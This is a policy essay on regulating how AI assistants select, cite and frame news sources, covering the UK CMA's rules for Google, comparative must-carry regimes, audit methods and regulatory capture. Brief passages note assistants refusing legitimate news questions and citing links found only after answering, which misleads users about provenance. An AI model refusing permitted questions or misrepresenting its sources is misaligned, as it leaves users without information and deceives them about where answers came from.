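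The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let any website withhold content collected for search from use in training AI models or in "grounding", which means giving a model retrieved pages on which to base its answer. The requirement covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. A regional newspaper can therefore stay in the ordinary search results while keeping its investigations out of the AI summaries. Google may not lower the newspaper's ranking for opting out or get the same content from another source. For AI search features, Google must already let publishers exclude whole sections of a website, and starting in March 2027 it must also let them exclude single pages.

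The rules apply to answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. The CMA tied the rules to the user's location partly because Google already tracks it. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide. Publishers elsewhere may therefore benefit even though their own governments have not required the controls.

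The CMA hopes that the power to withdraw will help publishers negotiate payment. It may help large or specialised ones. A newspaper whose stories also appear in five others has little leverage, because Google can summarise those instead and send them whatever clicks remain. Publishers would have to withdraw together to change that, and each would be tempted to stay in.

### What the CMA left out

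Google must also take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately in its AI search features and give users a clear way to reach the source content. The BBC, the Financial Times and many other publishers wanted stronger requirements, such as "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard. The CMA declined because it didn't want to prescribe a design that might make the product worse or hold back innovation. The final text also lets Google consider "design aesthetics" and source diversity.

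An earlier draft of the guidance referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that this was inherently difficult to determine and might force it to display dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links. The CMA accepted that the term was ambiguous and the task technically hard, and removed the term. Any future duty that depends on which outlet shaped an answer will face the same difficulty.

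The regulator also dropped a proposal that Google publish figures on the accuracy of its AI answers. It reasoned that being the only company to disclose them would put Google at a disadvantage, and that it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services. In the broadcasters' study, Gemini was about average on accuracy, which is consistent with the CMA's view, but far worse than the other assistants on sourcing. The sourcing result doesn't directly contradict the CMA, because the study tested the chatbot and not AI Overviews. Requiring the figures from every large assistant would be a better way to avoid an unfair comparison, but the CMA can't do that under a rule that binds only Google.

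A newspaper that finds a false claim attributed to it in an AI answer has no special complaints procedure. The CMA thought one would be too burdensome, given an index of billions of websites. The newspaper can press the existing thumbs-down button or withdraw the article. Withdrawal may protect its reputation, but it also removes a reliable source from the answer.

Google must give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI search features, and the CMA expects it to label visits that come from those features. Google must also publish compliance reports, every six months for the first year, according to the CMA. The figures should eventually show at least each publisher and the regulator how often people open cited sources.

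### Fair ranking and choice of assistant

A second requirement, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), deals more directly with how sources are selected. Google must rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI search features, and explain how it does so. The requirement starts on 17 December, according to techhelp.ca's *The UK just set legal limits on how Google runs search*. Like the German rule on media intermediaries, it is a non-discrimination duty, so if ministers later want Google to favour trustworthy news, they will have to reconcile that preference with it.

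The CMA also wants people to have a real choice of search service. In September, the CMA (2026) proposed showing Android and Chrome users a choice screen when they first use the product and a prompt every year after that. AI assistants such as ChatGPT could appear on the choice screen if they met certain criteria. The regulator has since closed the consultation and expects to decide by the end of the year.

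Every service on the choice screen would have to attribute publishers' content fairly. This is a clever way around the limits of the regime. The CMA can't impose conduct rules on OpenAI or Perplexity, because it hasn't designated them, but it can make fair attribution a condition of appearing on a screen they want to be on. The strength of that incentive depends on how valuable the screen is, and earlier choice screens took little of Google's share. Assistants may do better than rival search engines did, since many people already use them. KGI argued in March that the measures the CMA was then proposing would do little to open up distribution channels, and a yearly prompt on Google's own products doesn't affect a contract such as the one between Google and Apple.

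## Designing a duty for AI assistants

Britain's new rules require Google to credit its sources and rank them fairly, but they don't require it to prefer any outlet. Most of the older rules for television and radio favour particular services or content. Legislators who want to influence AI assistants' defaults could borrow from either kind.

| Regime | Who must comply | Who benefits | What they must do | Who checks, and how |
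|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cable | Cable systems | Local commercial and public stations | Carry the station, normally on its own channel number | FCC, after a station complains |
| UK programme guides | Guide providers | Public service channels | Give them the top channel numbers | Ofcom, under its code |
| UK smart TVs (no start date yet) | 15 designated platforms | Six designated apps | Give "appropriate" prominence | Ofcom, under its code, with fines |
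| UK voice assistants (from April 2027) | Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri | Listed BBC, commercial and community stations | Play a station when a listener names it | Ofcom, through complaints and information orders |
| UK AI search | Google | All web publishers | Attribute, link, offer an opt-out, rank fairly | CMA, through Google's compliance reports |
| German television menus | Makers of smart TVs and similar devices | Public broadcasters, regional programmes, listed private services | Make them easy to find | State media authorities |
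| German intermediaries | Search, social media and AI search with over a million monthly users | All providers of journalism | Disclose criteria, treat comparable content alike | State media authorities, mostly after complaints |
| Italian smart TVs | Device makers | Listed general interest services | Show a "Highlights" icon, two clicks at most | Media regulator, with fines |
| EU Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | Very large online platforms | Media that declare they meet set standards | Normally give 24 hours' notice before restricting content | Still unclear |
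| French radio | Private stations | French-language songs | Generally fill 40% of songs | Arcom, by counting plays |
| Canadian streaming | Streaming services | Canadian programmes | Promote and recommend them | CRTC, through each company's binding commitments |
| Canadian news payments | Dominant platforms that carry news | News publishers | Pay | Arbitrators, if bargaining fails |
| China | Recommendation services and chatbots | "Mainstream values", in practice often state media | Promote approved content, give acceptable answers | Internet regulator, through filings and tests |
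| Russia | News aggregators with over a million daily users | State-registered media | Answer for the accuracy of everything else | Courts and officials, through liability |

Three of the democratic regimes already cover generative AI: the British rules for voice assistants and for Google, and the German rules for intermediaries. None requires a company to favour particular outlets when a user asks an open question. The democratic rules that favour particular outlets mostly apply to menus and channel numbers. A law that made an assistant draw on the public broadcaster for its own answers would therefore be new among these democracies.

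Enforcement matters as much as the rest of a duty's design. Pay-TV companies in Brazil must carry 16 free channels and meet quotas for Brazilian programmes, but Radsch and Schiffrin report that the authorities rely on self-reporting and impose minimal penalties. A duty on AI assistants could easily be enforced just as weakly, because outsiders see so little of what assistants tell people.

Legislators could consider five duties for assistants: serve a source the user has named, cite and link, treat comparable sources alike, prefer listed sources, and present several views. Two questions show how differently these would work. A resident of an English town asks "What's happening in the town centre?" during a riot, and a parent asks "Is the MMR vaccine safe for my baby?" Facts about the riot change by the minute, few reporters are on the scene, and a false rumour can put people in danger. The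 evidence on the vaccine has built up over decades, so an assistant may answer well without searching the web, and the main risk is that it presents rare side effects misleadingly.

### Serving a source the user has named

Suppose the resident asks what the local newspaper is reporting about the riot. A duty modelled on the British radio rule would require the assistant to find the newspaper's latest coverage and either link to it or summarise it accurately. It would also bar the assistant from steering the resident to a competitor, as RadioToday says the radio rule does.

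This barely inconveniences users, because they get what they asked for. But the assistant could comply badly without openly refusing. It could find last month's article about the town centre, or quote one sentence from the newspaper and fill the rest of the answer with its own account. It might also wrongly report that the newspaper has published nothing. The BBC and EBU include "Inaccurate claim about source availability" among the errors in the toolkit they published alongside their accuracy study. An inspector could catch most of these failures by asking the assistant for news from a named publisher and comparing the answer with the publisher's website.

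The vaccine question is harder if the parent names an anti-vaccine website. Radio law avoids this problem by protecting only licensed stations. It also bans adding almost anything before the station plays, but a similar ban would be a mistake for assistants because the parent should also learn that the website contradicts the medical evidence. The law could let the assistant add a warning if it kept the warning separate from its summary of the source.

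The duty also has to depend on the publisher's cooperation. A newspaper that blocks the assistant's crawler can't reasonably complain that the assistant fails to summarise its reports, although the assistant could still link to its home page.

### Citing and linking

A duty to cite and link would require the assistant to show where the claims in its answer come from. Oster and Busch propose this for all AI search engines in Germany. They argue that links let users check an answer and help reveal possible copyright infringement, so companies shouldn't charge extra for the links.

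For the riot, links would be most useful beside the claims they support, with the time of publication, so the resident could see that a report of a closed bridge was three hours old. A company that wanted to do the minimum could hide a dozen links behind one small icon. It could also link to a national website that had rewritten the local newspaper's story, crediting the wrong publisher. The BBC/EBU toolkit has a separate category for wrongly attributed syndicated content, meaning material that one outlet supplies to others.

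If the assistant answers the vaccine question from training alone, it has no retrieved source to cite. The company could have it write the answer first and then search for a page that agrees. The link would still help the parent check the claim, but it would mislead them about where the answer came from. Outsiders would struggle to detect this. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a paper on how brands appear in AI search, cites research that distinguishes the pages an assistant apparently visited from those it cited. It warns against treating the citations shown as a complete record of what the assistant retrieved.

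The duty would add some clutter and perhaps a short delay for the user. Google's warning about dozens of irrelevant links would be justified if the law covered every page that contributed to an answer. Limiting the duty to the main factual claims would avoid most of that problem.

### Treating comparable sources alike

Oster and Busch would also extend Germany's non-discrimination duty to how assistants generate answers. During the riot, an assistant would not be allowed to ignore the local newspaper for refusing a licensing deal, or to favour a national one for signing one.

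Companies could evade this duty with a criterion that sounds neutral but always favours the same outlets. If an assistant ranked sources by how often other outlets cited them, as Yandex did, it would rank a small newspaper low even when that newspaper had the only reporter at the scene. An inspector with access to the system could test for bias by showing the model the same article under the names of two publishers with similar records and comparing how often it cited each.

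An anti-vaccine magazine might complain that the assistant never cites it. The company could reply that it applies the same standard of evidence to every publisher, which ought to count as an objective reason. But a company that feared such complaints might be slower to demote a site that spreads rumours, which would harm users.

Equal treatment doesn't guarantee journalists a place either. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of generative search engines, found that government sites received 33.0% of citations to the 25 most-cited websites and academic and scientific sources received 14.6%, while news outlets barely appeared. That mix could be right for a question about vaccine safety but would be poor for one about the riot, since government websites rarely report what is happening on a particular street. Because the right mix depends on the question, a low overall share for news outlets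 isn't evidence of discrimination.

### Preferring listed sources

This duty is the closest equivalent to television prominence. Oster and Busch want AI search engines to make "particularly trustworthy" providers, such as public broadcasters, easy to find, as the must-carry and findability rules do in German television law. The British plans for social media are similar. In one of the government's examples, reported by Tobitt, someone who searches for news on a social or video platform might see news publishers first. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the plans as treating public service news outlets as "trusted news providers".

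An assistant with such a duty would have to check the listed outlets first and, if any had a relevant and recent report, display at least one of those outlets. This protects the resident from rumours when a listed outlet has a reporter at the riot. If none does, the first reliable account may come from the police or an unlisted community website, and the resident needs to know immediately which streets to avoid. The duty should therefore require the assistant to consult listed outlets but let it use other sources too. The company could still evade the duty's purpose by citing the BBC for the town's population and taking its account of the violence from social media.

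The best sources for the vaccine question are medicines regulators and reviews of the research, so a list of news outlets would be unsuitable. A broadcaster's summary of those sources can introduce further errors. Lists would have to differ by subject, and the assistant's software would have to decide which subject a question belonged to. If someone asks whether a minister lied about a vaccine, both a health list and a news list seem relevant.

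Even the news list would be difficult to write. Enders Analysis' *Prominence for news online* (2026) calls defining "quality news" extremely difficult and designating providers almost as tricky. Deciding who should draw up the list is harder still and needs separate treatment.

### Presenting several views

A duty to present several views would apply to framing, which affects opinions more reliably than the order of sources. Citizens' right to receive information doesn't by itself settle whether this duty is legitimate, because both supporters and opponents can appeal to it. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the right might require governments to leave providers of information alone. It might also justify regulating them so that citizens are well informed, for example by requiring a chatbot to give contrasting answers to the same question.

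The duty shouldn't affect the part of an answer about the riot that says where a building is on fire, because that isn't a matter of viewpoint. But people disagree about why the riot started and whether the police responded well, so on those points the assistant would have to give the main views and attribute each to the people who hold it. It could comply in name only by giving four paragraphs to one view and adding that "others disagree", or by choosing the weakest version of the opposing view. An inspector could catch the first by counting words, but would have to understand the dispute to catch the second.

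The duty could do a lot of harm on the vaccine question. If the assistant had to put the claim that MMR causes autism beside the evidence against it, the parent might conclude that researchers were evenly divided. A law could exempt questions on which the evidence is clear, but someone would have to decide which those are. If the parent asked instead whether the state should make vaccination compulsory, several views would help, because that question is largely about values.

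Enforcement would also be expensive. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025), who study diversity in news recommendation, report that no ready-made software can reliably identify the viewpoints in an article. Labelling them by hand is slow and costly, and non-experts label inconsistently. Language models may make labelling cheaper, but people would still disagree about what to measure. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek explain that the right kind of diversity depends on one's idea of democracy. One person may want calm, impartial discussion, while another wants open conflict between opponents who accept each other as legitimate.

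### Measuring exposure share

A regulator that required a preference for listed sources could check it by measuring their exposure share, meaning their position-weighted share of all displayed sources. If each source's weight is 1 divided by its rank, the formula for one answer is:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} 1/i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of citations and $B$ is the set of ranks that beneficiaries occupy.

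Suppose an answer about the riot has six citations. Their weights are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.17, which add up to 2.45. If the two beneficiaries are in second and fifth place, their exposure share is (0.5 + 0.2)/2.45, or about 29%. If they are in first and second place, the share is (1 + 0.5)/2.45, or about 61%. A simple count of citations gives 33% in both cases.

Research on assistants often uses simple counts of the sources cited. fög (2025), a research centre at the University of Zurich, cites a study of ChatGPT and Perplexity before a British general election. About a third of the sources the assistants cited were established news media, and about a fifth were official sources such as Parliament's website. In an answer with six citations, a third is two citations, which could have anywhere from 15% to 61% of the exposure depending on where they appeared.

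The weights are a convention, though they have some basis for search results. They imply that a source loses half its exposure when it moves from first to second place, and in the browser-extension experiment, Google's top result lost 42% of its clicks after the same move. The weights are much harder to defend for citations in an AI answer, because few people open any of the cited sources. A regulator could instead weight each source by how many of the answer's claims it supports. This would measure influence better, but it would need much the same judgement about each source's contribution that the CMA considered too ambiguous and technically difficult to require of Google.

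A company could also raise the exposure share without helping anyone. If the listed outlets already hold the first two places and the company deletes the other four links, the share rises from 61% to 100%, but the outlets gain no links and the resident loses four sources. Any target would need a second measure, such as the number of different publishers cited.

Answers with no citations need separate treatment because the formula would divide zero by zero. If the regulator left them out, a company could improve its average by citing nothing whenever the listed outlets had little relevant material. The regulator should publish the proportion of answers without citations alongside the exposure share. It should also weight each question by how many people ask it, as France's music centre weights songs by their number of listeners.

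### How many questions an audit needs

For duties that an answer either meets or fails, such as linking its main claims, the regulator needs a compliance rate. The standard formula for the number of answers to test is:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384.2$$

Here $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, $e$ is the margin of error (5 percentage points) and $p$ is the expected compliance rate. The regulator sets $p$ to 0.5 because that value requires the largest sample. Rounding up gives 385 independent prompts, which is enough whatever the true rate is. If the regulator already knew that the rate was about 90%, 139 prompts would be enough.

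Software can send 385 prompts in minutes, but people may still have to check whether the links support the claims. The sample also covers only one assistant, one language and one type of question, so testing four assistants in two languages on both breaking news and health would take 16 samples, or 6,160 answers. Even then, the regulator couldn't prove every breach. If the law required 90% compliance and a company scored 88% on 385 answers, the margin of error would be about 3 points either way, and the company could plausibly argue that it had met the standard.

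The main difficulty is getting independent answers. An assistant may answer the same question differently each time, but those answers tend to resemble one another, so repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of times each question is asked and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If an inspector asks 77 questions five times each and the correlation is 0.5, the divisor is 3. The 385 answers give about as much information as 128 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to almost 9. To get back to 5 points, the inspector would have to ask 231 questions five times each.

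Personalisation also makes answers hard to inspect, because an inspector's new account has no history and shows only what the assistant tells new users. If the assistant remembers a parent's earlier worries about vaccines, that parent may get a different answer. Inspectors would not find it by prompting from empty accounts, however many prompts they sent. The regulator could build test accounts with invented histories, though real users are more varied than invented ones. It would do better to take a random sample of real conversations from the company's records, with names and other identifying details removed, but this would require legal access and strong privacy protection.

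An audit also needs to vary the wording of its questions. The BBC/EBU toolkit lists "inappropriate sensitivity to prompt wording", including a tendency to agree with the user, among the errors assistants make. An audit that used only neutral questions would miss how assistants answer when someone asks why the police are hiding the truth about the riot. The inspector also has to test during the riot, because an answer given at midnight is no evidence of what residents read at eight o'clock. Companies would have to keep records of such answers for a while.

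Results for one product may not apply to another, even one from the same company. *From Prompt to Recommendation* cites a large audit that found little overlap between the sources in Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini. It also cites an analysis of more than 366,000 citations, in which OpenAI, Perplexity and Google each had their own preferences.

In the UK, several publishers wanted an independent audit of Google as a baseline before the new attribution rules took effect. Google replied that an outside audit would be inefficient and disproportionate. The CMA decided not to require one and relies instead on an implementation plan, regular compliance reports and its power to demand information. This saves money but will make it harder for publishers to show whether attribution improved after December 2026.

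### Whether broadcasting rules fit assistants

Researchers have long had doubts about applying broadcasting rules to software that selects news. Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020), a group of 22 computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers, argued against transferring such rules directly to information systems in which media content is only one of many things people use. They wrote that regulation, if necessary, should address specific obstacles such as monopoly power, or give users more choice.

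They were writing about feeds and news websites, and part of their argument is weaker for assistants. A social media feed mixes news with holiday photographs, whereas an assistant's answer about a riot serves as a news bulletin. But neighbours who ask about the same riot may get different answers, so assistants don't necessarily give the public the shared information that broadcasting once did.

Many people use whichever assistant comes with their phone or search engine, and a few companies control those defaults. This justifies duties for the largest assistants but not for small ones, even though the old argument from scarce channels doesn't apply, because anyone can open another assistant. A clear threshold would also answer a reasonable complaint from CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. In *Concerns with the UKs Efforts to Institute Preferences for Public Broadcasters*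 (2026), CCIA objects that Ofcom's suggestion of prominence for news on "other platforms" could reach smart-speaker assistants and any other interface through which people find news.

Another objection is that an assistant has no fixed screen on which a regulator can reserve a place. This hardly matters for duties to cite sources or to serve a named source, because an inspector can check the result whatever the layout. To give preference to listed sources, the law could require a labelled panel of them beside the answer. A spoken answer has no room for a panel, and reading out web addresses would be tedious, so the assistant could briefly name its main source and send the links to the user's phone.

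Framing has no comparable solution. Lawmakers can list broadcasters, but they can't list acceptable accounts of a riot without deciding what people should think about it. China's test questions show that a state can set a pass rate for framing, but that the state then decides which answers pass. Such a duty would probably also be unconstitutional in the United States. Bernstein and colleagues warn that a system that maximises one measure of diversity without regard to its effects can leave the public more fragmented and polarised.

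Regulators could still require openness about framing. They could make companies publish their rules on contested subjects, test their assistants with matched questions from opposing sides and release the results. Researchers could then criticise a company's choices without an official deciding which answer was right. Oster and Busch suggest another modest requirement to tell users when an answer has been tailored to their presumed interests. The vaccine-hesitant parent would at least know that other people might see something different.

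### Open-weight models and withdrawal from news

A duty on the developer of an open-weight model would be easy to escape, because anyone can download the model and run or change it without the developer's involvement. Radsch and Schiffrin ask whether must-carry rules should apply to language models or to the applications built on them. Duties about sources fairly clearly belong with the application, because it handles search, ranking and links. The law should therefore bind the company that operates a large assistant, whichever model it uses. Someone who runs a model on a laptop would fall below any sensible threshold.

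A framing duty would be much easier to escape, because the operator of a small service could retrain the model. Even source duties would be less effective if people who distrusted the listed outlets moved to an assistant outside the rules. This is a good reason to keep any preference mild and easy to switch off.

Companies could also respond by withdrawing from news, as Meta did in Canada. Radsch and Schiffrin think must-carry rules could have prevented that. This is plausible for a social network, since a carriage duty would have required Meta to keep the publishers' posts available. An assistant writes its own answers, so the equivalent would be a duty to answer questions about the news, which is a much greater intrusion. It might also lead to worse answers, because a company that isn't confident in its information about a riot should be free to say so.

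The effect of a refusal depends on the question. If an assistant declines to describe the riot but links to the local newspaper and the police, the resident may be better off than with a doubtful summary. A parent who gets no answer about the vaccine may turn to a worse source. The BBC and EBU count refusals to answer legitimate news questions as errors. Regulators should at least publish refusal rates beside compliance rates, since a company could otherwise improve its score by answering only easy questions. They can also reduce the incentive to withdraw by choosing duties that cost little to meet, such as links, and keeping them separate from payment.

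### Letting users choose their sources

The simplest alternative to an official preference is to let people choose. Bernstein and colleagues want platforms to let users influence the algorithm and prioritise the media they want to see. This respects people's autonomy and requires no official list. It could work very well for the riot, since a resident who had picked the local newspaper would get its reports first.

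Optional settings have limited effect because most people leave them alone. The Decoder calls Google's "Preferred Sources" a fig leaf, because few users are likely to maintain a list and Google can point to the feature in court. That may be too harsh, since the feature is useful to those who want it, but The Decoder is right that a duty can't rely much on an optional setting.

A law could make choosing easier by requiring the assistant to offer a few nearby outlets, in random order, the first time someone asks about local events. The assistant could let the user skip the question and ask again a year later, and the user could take the list to a rival assistant. In the search engine experiments, people were much more willing to keep an unfamiliar service after using it for a while, which suggests that a trial period might work even better.

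Users could also choose a list of sources published by a library association, a patients' group or a newspaper, and the assistant would have to accept it. This resembles Bernstein and colleagues' proposal for several recommender systems to exist side by side. The parent could use a doctors' organisation's list for health questions and a different one for politics. Another parent could pick a list from an anti-vaccine group, so the assistant should remain free to point out when the evidence contradicts a chosen source.

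## Capture in democracies and the safeguards against it

Almost any duty on AI assistants requires someone to keep a list, write criteria or judge answers, and whoever controls that work can misuse it. Capture means using a public-interest rule to serve a government, established media or a regulated company, and all three kinds have occurred in democracies. Governments usually capture a rule by taking over the favoured outlet or the regulator. Established media do it by shaping the entry criteria, and large companies do it by offering deals that satisfy the rule on terms they choose.

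### Hungary

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the law in force before 2010 required Hungarian cable operators to carry every channel of the public broadcasters free of charge. Public channels kept must-carry rights after 2010, when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament and rewrote the media law. Fidesz therefore only had to gain control of the broadcaster that already had this privilege, and didn't need a new prominence rule.

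*Media Capture Monitoring Report* (Nemeth, 2025) describes how this worked in Hungary. Members of the new regulator, the Media Council, had to be elected by two-thirds of parliament. Such a requirement normally forces parties to compromise, but Fidesz had a two-thirds majority by itself and filled all five seats. The law declared public media independent, but a state fund controlled their money and content. Managers dismissed journalists who weren't aligned with the government, and leaked messages show editors receiving political instructions.

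The council used routine decisions in the same way. A Hungarian monitoring group found that 75% of media tenders between 2018 and 2021 went to radio stations that served Fidesz's interests. The council also classified political advertisements as "social purpose" messages, which exempted them from the limits on campaign advertising. Mertek Media Monitor and the Rule of Law Lab's *The Repression of Independent Media in Hungary, 2010–2025* (2026) puts Fidesz's direct or indirect control at roughly 80% of the country's media.

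After Fidesz lost power in 2026, Hungary's new parliament amended the media law by 145 votes to 39, with only Fidesz and its Christian Democrat allies against (Népszava's *Elfogadta az Országgyűlés a médiatörvény módosítását, csak a Fidesz-KDNP képviselői nem támogatták* (2026)). Sorbán (2026), in *Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting*, explains that the law replaced the public broadcaster and the state fund with two new companies. The governing party, the opposition and media professionals each nominate three members of a new supervisory board. The heads of the companies and the regulator will be chosen through open competitions.

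This is a clear improvement on paper. But the law also ended the terms of all Media Council members and public media heads, so a new majority removed the previous one's appointees by statute, as Fidesz had done in 2010. The bill put a minister in charge of public media until new heads took over (Lengyel 2026, *Benyújtotta a közmédia átalakítását célzó törvénycsomagot a Tisza, itt vannak a részletek*). Serdült (2026), in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia*, found that the bill broadly followed European models but kept some rules that a government could abuse to undermine editors. Portfolio.hu's *Heteken belül megváltozhat Magyarország közmédiája* (2026) also warned that old loopholes remained.

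Fidesz had given the council's head a nine-year term shortly before the 2022 election, so it is hard to see how else the new government could have restored the council's independence. But no one has found a rule that lets an honest majority undo capture while preventing a dishonest majority from repeating it.

### Poland

After winning the 2015 election, Poland's Law and Justice party passed a law that ended the terms of the public broadcasters' boards and let a minister appoint their successors. The public television company, TVP, became openly partisan, and cable and satellite operators still had to carry its main channels.

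The government later proposed to reserve the first five channel numbers for TVP, but withdrew the bill in 2023. The plan closely resembled the British rule on the first five slots, except that all five would have gone to one broadcaster that the governing party controlled. When the opposition took power in December 2023, its culture minister dismissed TVP's management and put the company into liquidation. Even some critics of Law and Justice doubted that this was legal.

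### The US order on "woke" AI

A government can also try to influence wording directly, without owning an outlet. The Trump administration's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and neutral, and that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem in time, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

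The order responds to some real failures, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers. In it, President Trump also writes that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market. But the order defines neutrality by naming one side's ideas. It counts the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI and names no dogma of the right. An assistant explaining why two groups earn different wages can hardly give a balanced answer without mentioning both concepts, if only to report criticism of them.

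The guidance that followed, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) from OMB, the White House budget office, repeats the two principles in drier language and drops the DEI example. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title. The guidance requires vendors to supply documents such as a usage policy and a model summary, and to give users a way to report biased answers.

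Agencies may also ask for system prompts, the results of tests with matched political questions, and details of any changes a company made to comply with another government's rules. A company that adjusted its model to satisfy a German or British duty might therefore have to explain the change to American officials.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, then drafted a standard contract clause. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to its "unbiased AI principles". Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the version in effect since 19 October 2026 mostly drops that term, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards factual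 and objective answers.

The clause, however, gives the government more discretion than the June draft did. The government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and it may suspend the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed performance problems. The Pentagon has told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and given them contract templates (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

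The order isn't a proven case of capture, because a government may choose the tools its own staff use and there is no public evidence that a company has changed its public assistant in response. The risk is that a company might prefer to train a single model that satisfies the government and sell it to everyone, since maintaining a separate political character for one customer costs money.

### Established media and the entry criteria

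The organisations that ask for prominence are mostly those that would receive it: the EBU for public broadcasters, VRT and its commercial rivals in Flanders, and newspaper associations in Britain. Their lobbying is legitimate and some of their arguments are good, but nobody in these consultations represents outlets that don't exist yet.

A privilege can also grow after an institution receives it. In 2005 Hungary's regulator registered a new public satellite channel, m3. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that this set a precedent under which public broadcasters could launch thematic channels with guaranteed free carriage and no legal limit on their number. The other public television company promptly announced plans for more channels. Ofcom's code for programme guides prevents this kind of growth by attaching prominence to particular channels. In Hungary, the public broadcasters'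 privilege also became more valuable to the party that later took them over.

Criteria can exclude small outlets without mentioning them. Britain's starting definition of a recognised news publisher requires news written by more than one person, so a reporter who works alone covering a town hall doesn't qualify. Internet-only stations can't join the British list for voice assistants, however good their news is. Radsch and Schiffrin report a similar criticism that Canada's broadcasting rules may entrench older broadcasters and marginalise new ones.

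Being listed can make it easier for an outlet to stay listed, because prominence brings readers and the revenue to pay for the staff and complaints procedures required for listing. An outlet left off the list has to meet the same costs with a smaller audience. Letting small publishers share a complaints body would help, as would a short provisional listing for new ones. The problem is worse for assistants because they display only a few links.

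### Deals that suit the largest companies

Radsch and Schiffrin report that Meta ended its brief 2021 news block in Australia only after securing amendments to the payment law. Under the final law, the minister had to consider a company's existing deals with publishers before designating it. Google and Meta signed such deals, and by 2024 no minister had designated either company.

Publishers received substantial payments from this arrangement, but the companies chose their partners and could decline to renew, as Meta did in 2024. The deals satisfied the government without creating any lasting duty. Google's payment in Canada is more secure because it rests on an official exemption, but it also gives publishers a reason to want Google to stay dominant, since a smaller search engine that took half of Google's users might owe them nothing.

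Carriage and prominence duties can also entrench large companies. Radsch and Schiffrin, who broadly favour must-carry, concede that it entrenches the platforms' power over distribution and might discourage investment in alternatives. A large AI company could satisfy a "trusted sources" duty by licensing articles from the national broadcaster and a few big newspapers and linking to them often. A small competitor might be exempt from the duty but still unable to afford the same articles. Regulators could reduce this advantage by refusing to count exclusive licences towards compliance.

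Company influence isn't always bad for the public. The GSA dropped much of its ideological wording after technology companies complained. In that case, a rule that kept companies out of the drafting would have removed one of the few checks on the government.

### Why framing is easier to abuse than carriage

A government generally has to control the outlets that benefit from a carriage rule before it can misuse the rule. Gaining that control takes time, and people can see it happening. Hungarians who distrusted public television knew which channel to avoid, and the broadcaster's name stayed on the screen.

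A government can abuse a framing duty even if it has no friendly outlet to promote. Once an official decides that an answer about wages or immigration isn't "neutral", the company has to change words that readers take for its own. No one can settle the dispute by checking a channel list, so the company has to guess what will pass, as under China's rule on mainstream values, and has reason to be cautious. The same legal text can also serve opposite purposes after an election. A future US administration could keep the neutrality wording but name a right-wing dogma, instead of DEI, as the kind to avoid.

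Source duties lie somewhere in between. If a captured regulator adds a loyal website to a list, users can at least see the link. But if the assistant draws its account from that website without citing it, users can't see where the account came from, and the source duty works as a framing duty.

### Why it matters that there are few assistants

Fidesz used ownership, licences and state advertising over 15 years to build its position in the media, yet independent outlets survived on readers' support. A government that wanted to influence AI answers would have to deal with far fewer companies. Suppose two assistants handle three-quarters of a country's questions about public affairs. Pressure on those two would affect all of those answers, on every subject at once, including answers about whether an independent newspaper is reliable.

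The danger of capture varies by country. In most of Europe, the largest assistants belong to foreign companies, and a minister in Budapest has much less influence over Google than over a Hungarian radio station. The US government has more influence over Google, through contracts and export licences. A European prominence law would give national governments a means of pressure they now mostly lack. That could counterbalance American influence, or it could expose assistants to pressure from a second government.

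### What each safeguard can do

The Council of Europe published the most complete set of safeguards in its 2021 guidance. Its premise is that states and platforms both have conflicts of interest, which can do harm even if nobody acts on them deliberately, because a vague idea of the "public interest" makes companies cautious. Under the guidance, the criteria for prominence should be neutral between viewpoints. Governments should not seek prominence for party messages, and the law should stop them from demanding it for their own statements except in a public emergency. Companies should separate decisions about prominence from their advertising business.

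These are good principles, but the note isn't binding, and Hungary belonged to the Council of Europe throughout the Orbán years. The note's advice to leave detailed criteria largely to platforms limits what a government can dictate, but it also lets companies shape the rules in their own favour. Ledger used the note to assess rules in Germany, France, Italy and the UK, and recommended that EU law apply it more systematically, for example by clarifying the role of independent regulators. In April 2026 the Council of Europe's member governments also called for independent oversight of how large platforms design their algorithms and interfaces (The Brussels Times' *European governments demand transparency on online algorithms*).

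The table compares the main safeguards. The ratings are judgements based on the cases in this and earlier sections.

| Safeguard | Against a government | Against established media | Against regulated companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator | Weak if one party can fill it | Fairly strong | Strong if it can demand data |
| Open criteria | Strong for lists, weak for framing | Weak, since incumbents help write them | Fairly strong |
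| Judicial review | Strong but slow | Useful to outlets that can afford it | Mixed, since companies can use it to delay |
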